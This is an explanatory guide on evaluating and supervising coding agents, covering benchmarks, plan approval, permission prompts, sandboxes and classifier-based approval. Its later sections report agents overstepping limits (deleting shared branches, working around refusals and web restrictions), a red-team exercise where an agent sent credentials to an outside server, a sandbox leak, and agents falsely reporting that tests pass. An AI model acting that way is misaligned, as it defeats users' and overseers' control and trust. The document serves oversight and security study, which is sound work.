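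Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The prompts are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, so the agent has to work out much of what the maintainer wants from the surrounding code.

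No maintainer reads the patches that agents submit. A grader applies the criteria that the maintainer wrote in advance, using several kinds of check.

| What the grader checks | How it checks |
| --- | --- |
| The patch solves the problem | Runs hidden tests; on open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and wording the agent chose |
| Nothing else broke, and the code builds and meets the style rules | Runs the project's own commands |
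| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The patch stays within its task | Limits which files and how many lines it may change |
| The code fits the project | A language model compares the diff with a criterion the maintainer wrote |

The third check takes little effort, and any team could copy it. But it can't establish that a test is right. In the `flush()` case, the developers' test failed on the old code, yet a wrong patch still passed it.

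Each criterion is either a *blocker*, meaning a maintainer would not merge a patch that fails it, or a lesser mark of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. To find gaps in the criteria, the task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader rejects it.

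One task from a C++ project asks for a helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning to the error stream with a standard prefix. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of each warning would move. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

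OpenAI might well call that too strict a test, since the task description does not forbid what Opus did. Cognition would presumably answer that a competent contributor would have known better. This disagreement probably has to be settled project by project. A requirement is fair if someone who had read the surrounding code could have inferred it, which nobody could have done with the name `get_annotation`.

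Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, keeps most of this method but makes the tasks harder. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers, and its model solutions change 89% more lines. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should fix both.

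The highest score that Anthropic reported in November 2026 was 49.1%, for its own Claude Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The figures for version 1.1 and most of those for 2.0 come from Cognition's launch.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
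| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | not given |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

These scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of attempts that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the score, which is 49% for Fable. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 is about 10 points on version 1.1 and 28 points on version 2.0, so how much worse a weaker model looks depends heavily on the difficulty of the tasks.

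A model's score and cost also depend on its reasoning-effort setting. Cognition reports each model at the setting where it scored best, and in Anthropic's comparison Fable ran at "Xhigh" and Carbon at "Medium". Franzen reports that Fable at "High" cost an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 needed its "Max" setting and $12.82 to get nearly the same score, although its price per token (the unit of text that models are billed for) is half of Fable's. Fable at "Max" cost $44.70 and scored lower than at "Xhigh".

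FrontierCode seems to be the best public guide to whether a patch is mergeable, though Cognition sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private. Keeping them private guards against memorised answers but also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited the other benchmarks.

### Running a private trial

Public benchmarks use other people's code. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses private company codebases. The best of eight combinations of model and agent software succeeded in 38.8% of attempts, but the benchmark has only ten tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test of models on the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, including graphic design and research planning. The leading models met about two-thirds of the criteria. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real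 work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six newer models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

A software team can do the same with its own closed issues. The steps below adapt METR's design and repair some of its weaknesses.

1. Pick 40 to 60 recently closed issues that have a merged human fix. Take them in sequence rather than choosing interesting ones, so that dull work appears in its usual proportion. The sample will still leave out requests that the team turned down, and so can't show whether an agent would notice that a task is a bad idea.
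2. For each issue, restore the codebase to the version before the fix and delete the later history, which contains the answer. Cut off access to the issue tracker as well. FrontierCode 1.1 gave zero to runs that had looked up a solution online, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes.
3. Hold back the tests that came with the human fix. Confirm that they fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and read them against the issue. If a test depends on a name or a message that nobody could infer, rewrite it or drop the task.
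4. Run each agent with the software, instructions and effort setting that the team would really use, and record the cost. Then run the hidden tests and the project's whole existing suite.
5. Put the patches that pass, a few that fail, and the human patches into one queue. Remove names and give every description the same format. Assign reviewers who did not write or review the original fix, and space out patches for the same issue, as METR did.
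6. Let the reviewers see the automated checks. Ask whether they would merge, what the main reason is if not, and how many minutes they spent.
7. Send the comments on refused patches back to the agent once and have the same reviewer look again.

The last step addresses an unfairness in METR's comparison. A merged human patch has usually been through review, while the agents' patches were first drafts. If the team still has the first version of the human pull request, that version is a better baseline for the agent's first attempt, and the merged version is a better baseline for its second attempt.

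Comparing patches from two agents and a human on each of 60 issues could take 180 reviews, or 60 hours at 20 minutes each. Reviewing only half of the human patches, as METR did, reduces the total to 50 hours but makes the human baseline less certain.

Even then, the trial can only detect large differences. If reviewers accept half of an agent's patches on 60 issues, the margin of error is about 13 points. Comparing two agents issue by issue is more sensitive because it counts only the issues where their results differ. Suppose reviewers accept only agent A's patch on ten of the 60 issues and only agent B's on four. A is then ahead by 10 percentage points, but two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Given that result, it makes more sense to choose by cost and reviewing time, or to add more issues, than to conclude that A is better.

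## Stating the task and approving the plan

Requests to coding agents often leave out something the agent needs to know. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, ran three coding agents with six models each on 163 tasks from real projects, and traced each failed attempt to the stage where it first went wrong. On average, the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks. The most common cause of failure was an unstated requirement that the agent did not work out, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the agent and model. The requests averaged about 300 words, but the typical one still left out four or five points that the solution depended on. A language model assigned the causes and always chose the earliest stage at fault, so the count leaves out later mistakes in the same attempt.

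A person can often supply a missing requirement in one sentence, and before the agent starts there is no code to read or undo.

### Turning a bug report into acceptance criteria

An *acceptance criterion* is a yes-or-no condition on the finished change that a test or a person can check. A task in SWE-RPG shows why a plain bug report isn't enough. OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data tables, has an import option called `trimStrings` that removes spaces from the start and end of each cell. According to the report, importing a TSV file (columns separated by tabs) removes those spaces even when the option is off. The report doesn't specify that the import of CSV files (columns separated by commas) should stay the same, so an agent could easily change both.

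Here is the same report rewritten for an agent. The CSV requirement comes from the benchmark, and the other details are illustrative.

| Part of the task | Instruction |
| --- | --- |
| Required behaviour | With `trimStrings` off, TSV import keeps the spaces at the start and end of every cell. |
| Behaviour that must not change | With `trimStrings` on, TSV import still removes them. CSV import gives the same results as before, with the option on or off. |
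| Out of bounds | Existing test files, importers for other formats, the version of the parsing library. |
| Evidence to return | A new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new; the command and output for all import tests; a list of changed files; anything assumed or left unchecked. |

The developers' two-line fix turns off automatic trimming in the library that reads TSV files. It doesn't depend on `trimStrings`, so it is worth checking that trimming still happens when the user wants it. The TSV and CSV code also appear to be in the same file, so a list of forbidden files can't protect CSV import, and the team needs a test for CSV import.

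The last row is for a command and its output because an agent's own report isn't enough. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which some agents wrote "all tests pass" without a matching check. Reviewers also want more than passing tests. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approving an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. An agent can help by returning the actual output for difficult inputs, such as a cell that contains only spaces.

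Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that agents need enough specification to make correctness checkable. That is a sensible place to stop, because a specification can always be made more detailed.

### Plan approval step by step

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a *plan mode*, in which the agent proposes its approach before changing anything. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, describe the usual sequence:

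1. The agent reads the relevant code, searches for whatever depends on it and runs commands to see how data moves through the program.
2. It writes a plan that names the files it will change and how.
3. The person edits the plan, asks for a revision or rejects it. This step can repeat.
4. The person accepts the plan, and only then does the agent write code.

A good plan for OpenRefine is to find the TSV branch of the import function, then turn off the library's trimming there. If the plan proposed changing code that TSV and CSV imports share, a reviewer who knew about the CSV requirement could reject it immediately. A reviewer who accepts a plan is approving an approach, whereas granting a permission prompt during a run approves a single action.

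Plans are most likely to lack detail about what must stay the same and how to check the result. Zhou and colleagues compared the agents' work with reference plans. Averaged over the six models, Claude Code's runs covered 79.7% of the points about where to make the change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and only 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Coverage fell in the same order for the other two agents.

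### HULA: what happened after approval

The best stage-by-stage record of plan approval comes from Atlassian, which in 2024 built an agent called HULA into Jira, its software task tracker. An engineer picked a Jira issue, reviewed HULA's list of files and its plan, reviewed the code, and then decided whether to open a pull request. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) covers 663 issues over two months.

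| Stage | Issues | Share of previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged it | 56 | 59% |

About 8% of the issues ended in a merge. Engineers approved most plans, but only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. By far the largest drop-off came when people saw the code. The pull request count may miss some useful work, because engineers could copy the generated code to their own branch and finish it there.

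In a survey of 109 users, 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue, half the approval rate for plans. The survey and the usage log measure different things, but the gap suggests that many engineers approved plans they had doubts about. That would be reasonable, since approving a plan took one click and they could still discard the code.

Short tickets seem to have made HULA less accurate as well. Atlassian's issues had a median length of 75 tokens, compared with 295 in SWE-bench Verified, because its teams settle many details in meetings and chats. HULA identified exactly the right files for 15% of a sample of Atlassian's issues and 84% of those in the benchmark. Atlassian's issues also covered more programming languages and needed larger changes, so length can't explain the whole difference.

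HULA's models are long out of date, and its success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported a total of about 900 merged pull requests. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a newer production system that concentrates human effort at a few gates where the decision has real consequences, instead of involving a person throughout planning and coding.

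### Whether people read the plans

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners about plan review. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or skipped the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the code later. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

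The researchers then built Waypoint, which makes plans easier to question. Its plans list the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, highlight unusual decisions and end every phase with yes-or-no criteria. Reviewers can attach a comment to any part. Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

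| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Reviewers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of the agent's implementation | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Six of the seven requests that agents dropped in ordinary plan mode concerned planned tests, a final check or working in small steps. One developer had asked the agent to finish by comparing the result with every requirement in the ticket. The agent copied this into its plan but never did it. Waypoint changed the plan format, the review screen and the agent's instructions together, so the experiment can't show which changes helped.

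All 32 implementations passed every test that the researchers had written for the tickets, as did 16 more that agents produced without a plan. For clearly written tickets, plan review therefore made no difference to whether the tested behaviour worked. It did add decisions missing from the ticket, such as keeping deleted items for 30 days. The tests missed a serious gap in one run, which completed the server side but left out the planned web and mobile changes.

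Developers were more willing to let an agent carry out a Waypoint plan, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the codebase. The quiz had only three questions and 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, a better-looking plan may raise developers' confidence more than their understanding.

Approving plans also takes a lot of time at scale. At 8.2 minutes each, plans for the 17,000 changes that Anthropic merges on a busy day would take about 2,300 hours to review, more than the earlier estimate for reading the patches. The 8.2-minute figure comes from sizeable features, so the average change would need less time, but a team that reviews every plan would mostly replace a backlog of patches with a backlog of plans. Poor plans can also do harm. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 agent runs in which good plans improved results but poor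 ones led to worse results than no plan.

### Getting the agent to ask

An agent can also ask for missing details. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE*. One model shortened the issues in SWE-bench Verified until important details were gone, and a second model, which had the full issue, answered the agents' questions. When the agents had to ask, their success rate was up to 74% higher than when they worked from the short version alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full issue.

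The models often didn't notice missing information when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the shortened issues when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear. That fell to 18% when it was told that questions were critical to success, and it asked needlessly on only 3% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording. The Claude Sonnet models asked the most useful questions because they read the code first and then asked about intended behaviour, which they could not learn from the code.

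Questions asked at the start can't replace later ones, because some gaps in a task appear only once work has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five pieces of information from each of 300 tasks or made them unclear. Half the tasks were in software engineering and half in database queries. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

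Four models solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for what was missing. The drop is steep partly because a task fails if even one gap remains. An agent with an 80% chance of spotting each of four gaps would spot them all only about 41% of the time.

Newer models ask much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, which combines both kinds of task, now gives Muse Wonder 1.0 a score of 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 77.33, compared with 38.33 for Opus 4.6. (The original results imply a lower score for Opus 4.6, so only comparisons within the leaderboard are safe.)

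Instructing an agent to ask questions can help, but the right wording depends on the agent. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tried to make commercial agents ask more. They raised Codex's success rate from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded to being told that it must ask, while Claude Code improved more when the instructions no longer let it infer answers from the codebase. A practical compromise is to request, along with the plan, a list of questions whose answers would change what the program does.

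### Standing instruction files

Some requirements apply to every task, such as how to run the tests or which libraries to use. Teams put these in a *standing instruction file*, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session.

Agents follow these files unevenly. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues wrote scripts to check individual instructions against 6,541 agent-made commits (saved sets of changes) in 268 codebases (*Do They Do as They Are Told?*, 2026). The agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. A team can write similar scripts to find out which lines in its own file have no effect.

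Agents seem especially unlikely to follow rules against doing something they are able to do. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether four agents followed open-source projects' policies on AI contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and none obeyed a rule to refuse the task or hand it to a person. Quoting the hand-over rule in the prompt didn't help, though few runs tested this.

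Instruction files don't seem to make agents solve more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect on success, while costs rose by over 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect in 288 runs and attributed the failures to weak implementation rather than missing knowledge of the codebase. Both studies judged patches by tests, which wouldn't show whether a patch follows the project conventions that maintainers care about. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that developer-written files did better than generated ones, and they advise including only what the agent can't learn from existing documentation.

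An outdated file can lead agents to break existing code. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which agents followed an outdated file in about 90% of their choices. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Someone needs to be responsible for updating the file when the code changes.

Software should enforce important rules. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a tool that turns written rules into automatic checks, which raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. Automatic checks matter more in long sessions, since *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance tends to fall as an agent writes more code.

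### A plan, tests first or a short prompt

| Approach | Main weakness | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short prompt | The agent guesses whatever is missing | Small, familiar changes that are easy to undo |
| Tests first | The code may fit only those tests | Bugs and calculations with known inputs and outputs |
| Plan approval | People skim, and the code can depart from the plan | Large features, unfamiliar code, work that affects other teams or sensitive components |

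In the tests-first approach, a person writes the tests, or approves ones the agent drafts, before the agent writes the code. This suits the OpenRefine bug well because three tests (TSV with the option off, TSV with it on, and CSV) capture nearly everything in the rewritten report, and a plan for a two-line fix would add little. Keeping some tests hidden from the agent helps, since agents can fit their code to the tests they see.

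Tests work less well when someone still has to decide what the feature should do, or when the result has to be judged by how it looks. In the Waypoint plans, 49 of the 210 criteria needed human judgment. For such work, the team can agree on the plan first and then turn as many criteria as possible into tests.

A patch can also follow a good plan and still be wrong. In the door example, "make the loop reach door 32" is a good plan, and the patch that stopped checking door 2 follows it.

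## Supervising the agent while it works

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions between the approved plan and the finished patch, and reviewing the patch won't reveal all their effects. A reviewer can reject a bad loop written by the agent in the door example, but the diff won't show whether the agent deleted the team's test database while trying to run the tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from the shared codebase. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database.

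### Prompts, sandboxes and undo

The oldest control is the *permission prompt*, where the agent stops before an action and waits for a yes or no. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code originally asked before changing any file or running any command except a few harmless ones such as `echo`, which prints text.

An *allowlist* names actions the agent may take without asking. Its rules can be narrow, such as allowing a code formatter, or broad, such as allowing any Python program. Allowing any Python program permits nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad.

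A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which the operating system blocks certain actions. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network connections by default. The agent rarely needs to ask permission within those limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox takes work to maintain because someone has to configure each new tool or connection the agent needs.

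While the agent works, a progress view lists the files it opens and the commands it runs, and the user can interrupt and redirect it at any point. The user can also return to a saved state, called a *checkpoint*. Version control, which stores successive versions of the source files, already provides much of this ability, but it can't restore work that nobody saved to it. Checkpoints also can't undo actions such as sending an email. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible, though a model did the classifying.

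### What a 97% acceptance rate shows

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, then reported 97% in August 2026. It takes this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them.

It is impossible to tell from an acceptance rate alone whether people refuse the right requests. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who refuses only harmful requests accepts 99%, and a person who presses Enter without reading accepts 100%. The published rates are lower than both, so people must also be refusing harmless actions, perhaps because they want the work done differently.

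Comparing commands with plans is a little more informative. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. But users normally ask for a better plan by rejecting the current one, and most commands need no improvement.

Measuring attention directly requires planting a request that should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automatic check (explained later in this section) blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six that the check let through, so using both would have stopped only 943.

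The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, and developers guarding their own systems would presumably do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Even so, a 13.6% refusal rate is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

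Approval prompts can be too frequent or too uninformative for users to review them well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information to judge. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that prompts for file edits usually come with a diff, while most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. Users therefore get less information about commands, which can do more damage than file edits.

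Some tools use past approvals to decide which actions to allow in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against this because developers may repeatedly approve an action out of habit, fatigue or delivery pressure, not because they want it approved every time. It is also unclear whether developers who read an agent's code carefully check its actions as closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied code review and action approval separately.

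### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Users can approve all of an agent's actions in advance, then watch and interrupt when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, found that users do this more as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their Claude Code sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

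Anthropic interprets the combination as active monitoring, because people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the numbers. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The study covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions was averaging about five a day and may always have worked differently from casual users.

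People now seem to interrupt Claude mainly to steer its work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the reason people gave most often was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a harmful action isn't among the common reasons listed. Nobody appears to have measured how many harmful actions people stop in time by watching the agent.

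Watching also gets harder as runs get longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a terminal for that long. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

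The agent can also stop on its own to consult the user. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Cosmic, a software company, gives the study's rates for the most complex goals as 16.4% of turns for the agent's questions and 7.1% for interruptions. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. These figures show that agents hand decisions back to people, but they don't measure whether agents stop at the right moments. Earlier tests found that models often fail to notice missing information.

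### Automatic approval by a classifier

Since the summer, the main coding tools have increasingly handed permission decisions to a *classifier*, a language model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it before it runs. Claude Code's version, auto mode, was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12, except in configurations that handle health data, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Cursor's version, Auto-review, is the default for new users (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*).

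| | Claude Code auto mode | Cursor Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What runs without the classifier | File reads and searches, edits inside the project, narrow allow-rules | Allowlisted and sandboxed actions |
| What the classifier sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The action in context; it can also open and search project files |
| What happens after a block | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way | The same |
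| When a person gets involved | When the agent asks, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When the agent can't continue after a block; about 7% of chats have at least one interruption |
| Published error rates | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked; 17% of dangerous ones missed | None |

Both systems mainly check whether the user authorised the action. If a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server, auto mode should block it, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive command output or file contents either, which protects it from hostile text planted there. With this limited input, it sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail such as the name of a job to cancel.

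Auto mode decides whether to block an action in two stages. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a slower check that reasons about them. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also released some dangerous actions that the first had caught, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real cases where the agent had overstepped.

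The 17% miss rate was measured on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The miss rate was lower, at 5.7%, on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It was 11% in the August study, but those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. The 17% figure is probably the best guide to ordinary overreach, where the action resembles what the user asked for.

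Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is only weak evidence for auto mode, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Cursor's published numbers measure workload rather than accuracy. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but no public data shows how many of those blocks were right or how many dangerous actions it allowed. Gomes and McPeak describe testing the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from internal use plus artificial dangerous cases, so Cursor presumably has the error rates.

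A classifier that reads only the command can also misjudge it, because the same command can have different effects in different projects. `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program, but a project's own settings decide what "clean" removes, and a faulty setting could delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no network connection. A model then judges what the command did, and Caper restores the earlier state if the model rejects the result.

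On tasks where a tool contained hidden harmful behaviour, 7.8% ended in harm under Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. It can only roll back effects that stay inside the copy, so it cuts off the network, which makes it a poor fit for work that needs live outside services.

### Two hundred actions in a day

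Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day that need approval, and 1% of them are harmful, which makes 2 harmful actions and 198 harmless ones. The 1% is assumed for easy arithmetic and is probably too high for ordinary work. The careful reviewer's rate is also assumed, but the other rates come from the studies above. In the table, people are assumed to refuse only harmful actions.

| Arrangement | Assumed rates | Prompts a day | Harmful actions that run |
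| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | | 0 | 2.0 |
| A person approves each action | Catches 13.6% | 200 | 1.7 |
| The same, late in a long session | Catches 5% | 200 | 1.9 |
| A very careful person | Catches 90% | 200 | 0.2 |
| Sandbox, with a person approving exceptions | 84% fewer prompts; catches 17% | 32 | 1.7 |
| Classifier | Misses 17%; blocks 0.4% of harmless actions | At most 2.5 | 0.3 |

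The classifier row comes from two small sums:

```
harmful actions missed:  2 x 0.17 = 0.34
actions blocked:         (2 x 0.83) + (198 x 0.004) = 1.66 + 0.79 = 2.45
```

Even if every action the classifier blocked became a prompt, the person would see two or three prompts a day, most of them about harmful actions. Over 20 working days, about 7 harmful actions would run under the classifier, 35 under manual approval and 40 with no approval. At ten seconds a prompt, manual approval takes 33 minutes a day, and the person answers about 735 prompts for each harmful action they stop. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, that rises to about 7,350 prompts.

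The sandbox row assumes the worst case, in which both harmful actions need an exception, so the person must review both. If the team grants no exceptions, neither action would run. Showing people fewer prompts does little unless they read the remaining ones more carefully.

A person would have to catch 83% of harmful actions to match the classifier. Someone approving a few commands on a live payment system might well catch that many, and Anthropic still recommends reviewing actions personally for high-stakes changes to production systems. The table also counts every harmful action equally, although one missed deletion of customer records could matter more than the other six misses that month.

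### Agents that work around a refusal

Every arrangement in the table assumes that a refused action stays refused. But *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. This is useful when the other path is safer. Auto mode only instructs the agent not to work around the block, and agents don't reliably follow instructions.

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases where Claude acted wrongly on real websites. It worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, got past limits on its own web-fetching tool, and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave neither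 the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, so the report can't be used to estimate how common this behaviour is. Most of the cases came to light after the fact, in a review of old transcripts that began in July. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Switching off access is a hard limit that holds whatever the agent or its user decides. An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why classifiers can't replace such limits. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included sending login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a check based on what the user wants had no basis for flagging it. Anthropic concluded that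 only limits on the environment would have helped, either by blocking the connection or by keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't reach them.

Hard limits can also fail. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in an isolated virtual machine, but an outside researcher showed that the agent could leak files through a network address the machine had to allow. Anthropic had to restrict what the agent could do at that address as well as which addresses it could contact.

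A team also needs a way to stop an agent without its cooperation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for the company's own evaluations that blocks an attempted escape from the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In auto mode, Claude Code brings in a person after a certain number of blocked actions, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask.

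For an ordinary team, a stop control should end the agent's process from outside, along with any helper agents and background jobs it has started. It should also cancel the agent's credentials so that anything still running can't use them. Cancelling credentials is easier if each session has its own limited set, as in Claude Cowork, because the user isn't locked out. The team should test the control on a harmless long-running task before they need it, and time how long everything takes to stop.

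## Testing the patch beyond its own tests

When the agent finishes, the team usually has a plausible patch and a new test, both written by the agent. Eight other checks can show that the patch is wrong. Four of them need little more than machine time and a look at the results, so a team can run them on every patch. The other four require someone to work out what the program should do, and are most useful where a mistake would do serious harm.

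### Running the new test on the old code

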